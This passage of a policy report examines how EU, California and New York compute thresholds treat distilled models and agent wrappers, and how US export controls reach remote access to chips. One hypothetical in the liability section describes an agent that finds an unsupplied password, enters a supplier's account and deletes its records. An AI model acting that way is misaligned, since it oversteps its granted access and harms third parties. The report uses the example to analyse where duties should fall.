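The first part measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at temperature *T*. The second is the ordinary training loss, which is high when the student gives the correct token a low probability at a temperature of 1. The developer balances the two by choosing α between 0 and 1. The factor *T*² compensates for higher temperatures, which shrink the first part's effect on the weights by roughly that factor.

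This method needs the teacher's scores, so it suits a company that owns the teacher. An outsider with API access usually receives only text, but can still collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them token by token, with the loss −Σ log q(token). A single answer of "Canberra" doesn't show how likely the teacher was to write "Sydney". But if the outsider asks often enough, "Sydney" will appear about as often as the teacher's probabilities imply. Text therefore provides a noisier version of the same information, and an outsider can make up for much of the noise by collecting more text.

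The student can be trained with little computing because it learns from worked answers that the teacher may have learned to produce only after many failed attempts, and because it usually starts from a base model already trained on language and facts. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training computing. DistilBERT handled much narrower tasks than today's models do, so the 3% figure doesn't show how much computing distillation takes now.

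Developers distil mostly for commercial reasons, because smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. If a compute threshold stops covering some models as a result, this is drift, unless a developer chose distillation to stay below the threshold.

### What each law counts

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The EU's total includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. If a developer has a teacher model write a million answers to train a student model, the student's total includes the compute used to generate those answers but apparently not the compute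 used to train the teacher. Epoch AI describes this as typical of current policies, which leave out the teacher's training compute even though it largely determines what the student can learn.

California and New York set the training compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to the California Department of Technology, the count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. New York's wording is almost identical. Neither state's wording mentions synthetic data. A student model that starts from its own base is not a modified version of its teacher, so on the natural reading these states also exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total.

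The two states also require the developer to have done the computing itself. They define a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to cross the threshold. If a start-up downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars, the result is arguably a frontier model, because the original run counts. But the start-up is not a frontier developer, so it has no obligations under either state's law.

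Under the European Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other. The company's duties as provider, such as documenting the new training data, cover only the modification.

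### A worked example

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, for *N* parameters and *D* tokens. Generating *D* tokens takes about 2 × *N* × *D* FLOP, because the model only runs forwards, with roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Training also requires a backward pass to calculate how to adjust each weight, which takes about another 4 × *N* × *D* FLOP.

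The figures below are illustrative. A developer takes a base model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. A teacher model writes 800,000 reasoning traces, which are answers with the working shown. They average 8,000 tokens each, for a total of 6.4 billion tokens, and the student trains on them twice. The teacher activates 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so only those count toward its compute.

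| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Teacher writes the traces | 2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (6.4 × 10⁹) | 4.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Student trains on them twice | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.28 × 10¹⁰) | 5.4 × 10²¹ |
| Distillation in total | Sum of the last two steps | 5.9 × 10²¹ |

Distillation adds 0.1% to the compute used to train the base model. The formulas leave out some of the compute needed to process long texts, and a developer would normally discard many of the teacher's answers. Even if the teacher generated four answers for every one kept, the total would be only 7.3 × 10²¹ operations.

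In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, most of them written with its reasoning model R1, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This student model solved 70% of the problems in a difficult 2024 American school mathematics contest, compared with about 80% for R1. Mathematics is a favorable test of the method because a developer can check the answers and keep only the correct ones. A student may copy its teacher less well in subjects where answers can't be checked.

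The change would not trigger any of the legal thresholds. The student's total stays at about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and far below the states' threshold. The one-third rule would apply only if the modification used more than 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around 360 times what the developer used. Even the stricter fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP is more than five times what the developer used.

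One fix is to add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. If this teacher also learned from 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total to 9.6 × 10²⁴, still just under 10²⁵. A larger teacher would add more, but a developer that bought its answers through an API would not know how much compute its training took. The rule would also count the same teacher again for each of its students, including weak ones that pose no danger.

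### Proposals for adjusting the count

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four techniques that raise a model's ability without a matching rise in the official count. They recommend a correction for each:

- **Fine-tuning.** Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.
- **Model reuse, including distillation.** Assume that it may have saved up to ten times the computing.
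- **Model expansion**, which enlarges a trained model instead of starting again. Assume a saving of 20–76%.
- **Inference**, the computing a model uses to answer. Allow for a developer that spends more there and less on training. Using 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer can usually replace about 99% of the training compute.

A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer might have avoided reporting by training a model to just below the threshold and then adding a second round of training that was also below it. California and New York have closed that gap by including later training in their definitions.

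The correction for distillation is harder to apply. If a regulator multiplied all the training compute in the worked example by ten, the total would be 6.3 × 10²⁵, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The same would happen to a 70-billion-parameter model distilled only to write more polite emails. Multiplying just the distillation compute would give 5.9 × 10²², too little to change the model's category. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates rest on experiments that were not designed to measure such savings. Their tenfold figure is more useful as a warning about how wrong the count might be than as a number to put in a statute.

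Epoch AI doubts that any simple correction would work, because the same amount of computing can have very different effects. It compares GPT-4o with o1-high, an OpenAI model that probably started from GPT-4o and received additional training in reasoning. The score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and on hard mathematics problems from 50% to 95%. The o1 model also spent longer on each answer, so the extra training does not explain the whole improvement. Epoch AI guesses that this training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. If that is right, a law that adds the two kinds of training together would count the reasoning training as less than a tenth of the total, even though it produced much of the improvement.

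The count also leaves out some computing altogether. Developers train separate reward models to grade answers during reinforcement learning, and use models to filter data or build practice tasks. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much computing as pre-training, although Epoch AI calls that an extreme case.

Yet Epoch AI wants legislators to keep using compute. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, an auditor can check the figure afterwards, and the most capable models will probably continue to come from the developers that spend the most. On this view, the threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. This is a reasonable response to the complaint that compute measures danger badly, but a weaker one to the problem of distillation, because the models that fall below the threshold can include some that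 should be examined.

### New York's clause on distilled models

New York briefly addressed distillation in the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. A model qualified as a frontier model if it took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, or if a developer produced it by distilling such a model and the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. The definition of distillation included training on a larger model's output, so it covered training on text from an API.

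The text Hochul signed in March 2026 repealed the whole article and replaced it. The new definition in the New York State Senate's bill omits both the distillation clause and the $100 million condition.

New York most likely dropped the distillation clause to match California's law. Hochul had signed the original on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the new definition copies California's, which never mentioned distillation. If so, the clause was dropped as part of a larger bargain, and its removal is poor evidence that legislators had considered distilled models and decided they were safe.

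The clause would also have applied less widely than it seems. The original act placed its duties on "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A small firm that spent $6 million distilling somebody else's model would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the act. The clause would mainly have applied to big companies that distilled their own models. It also required the teacher to be above 10²⁶. At the prices of rented chips, the worked example would cost thousands of dollars, far less than $5 million.

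California had considered a broader test two years earlier. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a May 2024 draft of SB 1047, the bill that preceded SB 53. The draft also covered models likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and a distilled model might have met that description. The final bill replaced this test with fixed thresholds for fine-tuned models, 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, questioning in his veto message whether cost and computation were the right basis for regulation. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on computation and the developer's revenue.

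### Allegations against Chinese developers

Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a House of Representatives committee the same month. The counts are Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot check which customers were behind the accounts or what they did with the answers.

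DeepSeek had faced a similar accusation from OpenAI in 2025. The company told reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September, that it had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had learned from web pages that might contain AI-written text. That answer is plausible for R1's base model, since such text is common on the web, but it doesn't address the later claims about Claude.

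In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told federal agencies that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with American developers. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation.

The dispute is about breach of contract, competition and access to American technology, and compute thresholds have little bearing on it. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, one pass through all of them with a 70-billion-parameter student would take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 0.2% of the compute used to train its base model. A regulator who watched only training compute would miss even a campaign of that size. The teacher's provider is better placed to notice it, because the requests arrive at its servers.

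### Claude models below the threshold

American developers' own models can fall below the threshold too, as most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 did. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, explained why on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He attributed much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

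backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Anthropic did not list the models, but one commenter on the thread, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that several versions of Claude Opus 4 are below the line and that the larger Mythos and Fable models are above it. Nesov had previously put Opus 4 at 3 × 10²⁶, so if the new guess is right, the earlier estimate was at least three times too high. Even well-informed outsiders evidently cannot tell whether a model is above the line.

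Kaplan's data also show how much training after pre-training can add to a model's capabilities. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training alone could lead developers to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. That shift would be avoidance of the limit, but it would be hard to distinguish from what developers already do for commercial reasons.

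The legal effect of a lower count depends on the developer's other models. Anyone who "has trained" one frontier model is a frontier developer from then on, and the word "most" in Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the company has trained at least one. But the main duties apply to the developer's frontier models, which don't include a model below the compute threshold, however capable it is. The table assumes that the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million and that the New York law is in force.

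| Duty | Model below 10²⁶, from a developer that has also trained a larger one | Model below 10²⁶, from a developer that has never crossed the line |
|---|---|---|
| Public transparency report at deployment | Not for this model | None |
| Safety framework | Still required, but need not cover this model | None |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | Only for the larger model | None |
| Incident reports | Only for incidents involving the larger model | None |
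| Registration and fees in New York | Due while the developer develops, deploys or operates the larger model there | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers in California | Still applies to the developer | None under this law |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Apply above 10²⁵ | Apply above 10²⁵ |

Both state laws define catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, and they require developers to report only incidents that involve one. If a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the frontier threshold, caused fifty-one deaths, neither law would require its developer to report the incident to the state.

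The ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk similarly covers only claims about a developer's frontier models, not claims about a smaller model. But a large developer must also be truthful about whether it follows its own framework. If it has voluntarily extended the framework to all its models, that promise becomes enforceable, because New York can penalise a large developer for failing to comply with its framework.

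California's whistleblower protections cover the developer's employees, so they still apply when one of its models falls below the compute threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the employer's duties, which include notifying staff of their rights and keeping an anonymous reporting channel. But an employee worried about a smaller model would be less certain of protection, because the law mainly protects reports of catastrophic risk and violations of the act.

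The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a Claude model that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would still count as posing systemic risk. Some of the models may fall below even that threshold, since Anthropic wrote that many used "considerably less" than 10²⁶. The Commission could still designate such a model because of its capabilities. Neither state gives its officials a similar power to bring an individual model under the law.

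Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to escape these duties. It has asked for the lower threshold of 10²⁵, and better algorithms would have reduced the computing its models needed regardless of the law. Anthropic also publishes system cards voluntarily, so the public loses little information for now, but the public can no longer insist on that information if the company changes its mind.

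### Raising and lowering the threshold

The Commission can amend the EU's threshold without new legislation to reflect better algorithms or hardware. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, but only the legislature can make them. The department must favour definitions that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training starts. A compute threshold is fairly easy to apply before training but, given Anthropic's disclosure, rather hard for outsiders to verify. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Newsom's office has also proposed baseline standards for all AI companies. These could make the threshold less important.

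Legislators also have reason to fear a low threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have crossed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have crossed 10²⁶. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made the economic version of this argument on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he objected that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the compute used for leading models, roughly 10²⁷, and would burden smaller developers. Kaplan's disclosure four days later undercut the comparison by showing that some frontier models used less than ten times the threshold. The concern about smaller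 developers remains, but a law can address it with a revenue test like the states' $500 million.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, takes the fear of a low threshold further by allowing its compute threshold to rise but never fall. That would make sense if each generation of dangerous models needed more computing than the last, because a fixed threshold would gradually cover more ordinary models. But distillation and better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. As a result, although more models cross any fixed threshold each year, some can now be highly capable without crossing it.

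*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version of the bill in November, with a new category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. If the final text keeps the one-way rule, officials could raise the computing threshold to exempt developers whose large models prove harmless. But if a developer reproduced a dangerous model with a third of the original computing and fell below the threshold, officials could not lower it to cover that model until Congress changed the law.

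## Agents built on another company's model

An agent wrapper can make a model much more useful and more dangerous without adding any training compute, whereas distillation adds a little. A small firm can write a wrapper around a model that it reaches through an API, leaving the weights unchanged. Rules that count training compute, or that apply only to whoever trained the model, do not cover the change.

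### From answers to actions

A language model takes in text and produces text. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its online shop is down. The wrapper, which is ordinary software, runs a loop:

1. It sends the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model replies with the name of a tool and an input for it, such as a request to read the server's error log.
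3. The wrapper runs the tool and adds the result to the record.
4. It sends the longer record back to the model, and continues until the model reports that it has finished or the wrapper reaches a limit on steps or spending.

The model acts on the server only through the wrapper, whose author decides which tools exist, whether they can delete files or only read them, and whether a person must approve each action. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) list five features of an agent: it plans, uses outside tools, takes intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things in the outside world, and adjusts its plan to the results. They regard tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

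A wrapper can also store notes and resend them to the model, which retains nothing between calls. It can call the model several times for one step, for example once to write a program and again to look for errors. Checking helps because errors accumulate. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes 36% of such tasks (0.95²⁰). If the wrapper catches every failed step and lets the model retry once, the success rate rises to 99.75% per step and 95% for the whole task. Real agents gain less, since they miss some mistakes and repeat others.

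Running an agent takes more computing at the time of use, none of which counts as training. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record and the wrapper resends the whole record every time, the model processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million, tokens over 50 steps. Providers can reuse some of the earlier calculation, but the total is still far more than for a single answer.

### How much the wrapper matters

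SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software, which a model must fix with code that passes tests it cannot see. Epoch AI found in 2025 that changing only the wrapper shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15%.

In February 2025, Anthropic tested how using more computing power affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on 489 of these tasks. With a simple wrapper, the model solved 63.7% of them. In the setup that used more computing power, the model wrote several corrections for each task, the wrapper discarded any that broke existing tests, and a scoring model chose among the rest. This setup solved 70.3%, about 32 more tasks.

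In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested how well models could hack simulated networks, one of which required 32 steps. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the agent. But using a better model made a bigger difference. On the 32-step network with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

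These results support leaving the heaviest duties with the model's developer, whose work accounts for most of an agent's ability. But a developer that tests its model with a simple wrapper and a small budget will underestimate what its customers can do with it.

### Models and systems in the EU

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its distinction between models and systems applies to them. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent built on another firm's model involves both a regulated model and a regulated system, often with a different company responsible for each. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that builds someone else's model into a chatbot under its own brand is the provider of the system but not of the model, even after modest fine-tuning. Writing a wrapper involves no training, so it cannot trigger the one-third rule for modified models.

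In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says that an agent is typically an AI system that contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for both apply. Agents must not manipulate people in harmful ways, and those that interact with people or generate content have been subject to the transparency rules since August 2026. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must account for agentic use in their risk management. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

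Beyond this, a provider's obligations depend on the system's purpose. While preparing the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The demanding rules cover high-risk systems, mainly those with a listed purpose, such as recruitment, credit scoring or grading students. These rules start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices follow on 2 August 2028. An agent that ranks CVs will be high-risk. An agent that writes, tests and installs software mostly faces only the transparency rules, although cybersecurity law may apply if its code ends up in a product.

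### When Article 25 makes a company a provider

A firm that builds a new agent and sells it is the provider of that system under the Act's ordinary definition. Article 25 matters when a company starts from a system that somebody else has already supplied. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

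- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk; or
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

All three events involve high-risk systems because Article 25 assigns work that the Act requires only for those systems. That work includes managing risks, keeping logs, arranging human oversight and assessing the system before sale. A firm that gives a general office assistant hacking tools and lets it run for a thousand steps has greatly changed what the assistant can do, but none of the three events has occurred unless the resulting system has a listed purpose. The Commission can add purposes to the list without new legislation, but only after it has identified the danger.

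*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, applies the third event to recruitment. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input.) A company clearly becomes a provider if it builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose system that it accesses through an API. It is less clear whether an employer becomes one if it gives all its staff a general assistant and personnel staff then use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. A low threshold could turn many employers into providers of high-risk systems.

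If a manager tells an agent to fill a vacancy and it starts ranking applicants on its own, nobody has deliberately changed its purpose. CERRE concludes that the third event is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify some of these agents as high-risk from the start. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not help if the advertising promotes them. The Commission would also assess linked components as a whole, including agents that coordinate their actions, so a company could not avoid the classification by dividing a recruitment tool into modules that each look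 harmless. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to Aereo's thousands of antennas. But these guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind courts.

The draft gives sellers of general-purpose agents a reason to rule out high-risk uses throughout their materials. An employer that ignores the exclusion and uses the agent to rank applicants would become the provider. Normally the original provider must give the new one technical documentation, information on known failures and access for testing. It doesn't have to if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A shop with 40 employees could therefore have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

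Another paragraph of Article 25 may help the shop. According to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), it requires companies that supply inputs to high-risk systems to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help they will give. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of inputs. Free open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. The paragraph has no exception for suppliers that ruled out high-risk use, and CERRE finds it unclear whether they must still cooperate.

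A hosted model can also change without any action by the builder of an agent that uses it. Whether a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a model change depends partly on whether its provider planned for such changes in the first assessment. A change to one system can also affect others. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that links four AI systems. An update makes one system's estimates of surgical risk more accurate, but an unchanged ward alarm calibrated on the old estimates may then work less well. The same could happen in a chain of agents that pass work to one another.

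### Who is a frontier developer in California and New York

In California and New York, a company is a frontier developer only if it has trained a frontier model or started to. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to New York's amended act, companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, including through an API, are not frontier developers. New York borrowed these definitions from California. An agent company with $3 billion in revenue that has never trained a frontier model therefore has no duties as a frontier developer in either state, however capable its agents are.

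The model's developer has duties because offering an API counts as deployment. But the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it.

The exclusion covers only some of the harm done through another company's agent. If an agent shuts down a city's water supply and the model planned the attack, the model contributed materially. The exclusion would apply if the model reported a pressure reading correctly and a bug in the wrapper then opened the wrong valve. The case is harder to classify if a wrapper has the model try 10,000 variations of a mediocre attack until one works. Neither law defines "materially", so a developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the model or the wrapper's repeated attempts caused the damage.

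When the exclusion does apply, neither company has to plan for the risk under these laws, because the risk falls outside the model developer's duties and the company that built the wrapper is not a frontier developer.

### An agent deletes the wrong records

Suppose an eight-person firm in Lisbon sells an agent that reduces companies' data-storage bills. An American developer with $2 billion in revenue hosts the underlying model, which it trained using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A furniture retailer with shops in Lisbon and New York gives the agent the password to its storage account. The agent finds another password in an old file, uses it to enter a supplier's account, and deletes the supplier's order records, causing a $4 million loss.

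The table lists what each company owed before this happened, and assumes that New York's law was in force.

| Company | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Technical documentation; information for the agent builder on what the model can and cannot do; copyright policy and training summary; assessment and reduction of systemic risk, including from agentic use; security for the model | A safety framework; a public transparency report when it opened the API; regular summaries of risk from internal use; registration in New York |
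| Agent builder | No banned practices; disclosure that people are dealing with AI, where the agent interacts with them | Nothing |
| Retailer | No banned practices | Nothing |

All three companies could have obeyed these rules and the agent would still have deleted the records. The developer's main safety duties concern far larger harms. The state laws define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. These rules did not require the builder to restrict the agent's permissions, keep a log or ask a person to approve deletions, though other laws may have required some of this. Nannini and colleagues identify eight other EU instruments that can apply to agents, including data protection and cybersecurity rules. The supplier may also be able to sue for its loss.

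Suppose that after the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the same firm sells the retailer an agent that ranks job applicants. The firm would have to manage risks, test the agent's accuracy and security, make it keep logs, design it for human oversight, assess it before sale and register it. The retailer would have to follow the instructions, monitor the agent and assign a competent person to oversee it. The model's developer would have to agree in writing on the information and help it would provide.

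The EU therefore already divides duties among the three companies in detail, but whether this division applies depends on the agent's purpose. An agent that can only read and rank CVs must meet far more rules than one that can delete another company's records. This is reasonable if the main concern is discrimination against job applicants, but it leaves out harm that comes from an agent's access and permissions.

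### Who should have the duties

One view is that duties should fall on whoever is able to fix the problem. In the storage example, the builder could have stopped the agent from using any password the customer had not supplied. The retailer could have given the agent an account that could not delete anything. The model's developer could have trained the model to stop when it found an unfamiliar password, but could not know which accounts the retailer was entitled to enter, because the developer receives the text of each step through its API but not the retailer's contract with its supplier.

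Meyers and colleagues make a similar argument about the business user, who sets an agent's goals, surroundings and limits and so can fit the safeguards to them. The AI Act instead puts most of the burden on providers. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, call for "a fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents and their tools. They argue that interactions between several agents create new risks there. Testing the model alone would miss these risks.

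The opposing view is that wrapper builders are too numerous and too small to take on frontier developers' duties. A $200,000 risk assessment would take 0.01% of annual revenue from a developer with $2 billion, but 20% from a firm with $1 million. A small firm also cannot examine the weights of a hosted model, so it would be paying for an assessment it is poorly equipped to do. Even the existing EU rules may be too much for some. Meyers and colleagues point out that modern software has so many components that a small provider may struggle to get a written agreement from every supplier. The developer, by contrast, can correct its model once, and the correction applies to every agent that uses it.

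But leaving everything to the developer also has drawbacks. A developer with thousands of API customers cannot easily track what each one builds, and CERRE notes that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A developer responsible for every agent would probably forbid more uses and demand more information from its customers, some of which compete with it. Meyers and colleagues warn that control over API access could already give a few large developers considerable influence over smaller firms.

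The two views conflict less once the duties are separated. An eight-person firm can write down which accounts its agent may enter and what the agent may do in them, and it is the only company that can build those limits into the agent. Nobody needs the firm to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nannini and colleagues propose that a builder start by listing all the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. They also want the limits on its permissions to sit outside the model, so that ordinary software blocks a forbidden deletion even if the model issues the command. Such measures take more work as the number of things an agent can do grows, so a firm with a simple product would have little to do.

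Keeping records is another duty a small builder can manage. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* recommends that a log show what the agent asked to do, what happened, and which versions of the model and its policies were active. In the storage example, such a log would help establish whether the model ignored an instruction or the wrapper never gave it one.

Other builders could learn from that answer only if someone passed it on. Meyers and colleagues found that the AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk to exchange information on serious incidents with the firms that build on their models. To avoid duplicated work, they would still give one company the main responsibility before a product goes on sale. After that, they would require every company in the chain to share what the others need to resolve an incident. This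 matters more for agents than for most software because some of the risks will appear only after customers connect the agents to their own systems.

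## US export controls: from shipped goods to remote access

The AI laws of the EU, California and New York mention use as well as copying, so they cover hosted models. American export controls are much older and apply when someone sends something abroad. A foreign customer who rents a computer in Virginia, or queries a model there, receives only results, so for years the government held that renting out a computer was not an export. In 2026 it extended its controls to remote access twice, first for two AI models and then for chips.

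The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers controls on items with both civilian and military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company may need a licence to send such an item out of the United States, move it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country, depending on the item and the recipient. The law also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

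### The cloud opinions

In October 2008, someone asked BIS whether these rules applied to cloud computing, then a new business. In an advisory opinion the following January, BIS (2009) answered that supplying computing capacity is a service the regulations do not cover, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

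The opinion had two limits. Sending a customer controlled software or unpublished technical manuals would still be an export. An American provider would also need a licence if it knew that its service would directly help someone build chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in certain countries. This second rule covers the service itself, but it applies only if the provider knows what a particular customer is doing.

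BIS issued another opinion on cloud computing in 2011, and its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software. Some foreign governments needed a licence to obtain certain encryption programs. BIS found that if their officials ran such a program on an American server without downloading it, no software was exported, so it had no basis for requiring a licence. The Free Software Foundation had reasoned the same way about hosted GPL programs.

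### Chips rented abroad

The 2009 answer became more important in October 2022, when BIS began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips. A Chinese company needed a licence to import the best processors, but a data centre in a third country could buy them and rent them out. According to the law firm Wiley's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), American export controls did not prevent this until November 2026.

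The Wall Street Journal described one such case in 2025. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, and the engineers planned to train a model on them and take it home. This looks like an attempt to avoid the export controls, since few companies would carry their training data abroad by hand if they could buy the chips at home. Other Chinese companies rent abroad for ordinary reasons, such as serving customers in South-East Asia.

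Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. BIS replied that such purchases had needed a licence since 2023, wherever the subsidiary was. The law therefore treated a Chinese-owned firm abroad differently depending on whether it bought chips or rented them from another company there.

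The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS regulate remote access to any item covered by its export rules. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a post by a data-centre services firm. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

### What the November rule covers

Without waiting for the bill, BIS issued a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, and it is taking comments until 19 January. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

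The rule still applies when a chip is moved, but it adds a condition about how the chip will be used. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. The rule does not classify renting out a chip as an export.

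According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

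At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company that stays below BIS's limit would therefore struggle to train a very large model from scratch. But it could complete the distillation in the earlier worked example, which takes 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, in less than six hours.

The table shows how the rules treat a Chinese company that wants to use H100s.

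| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
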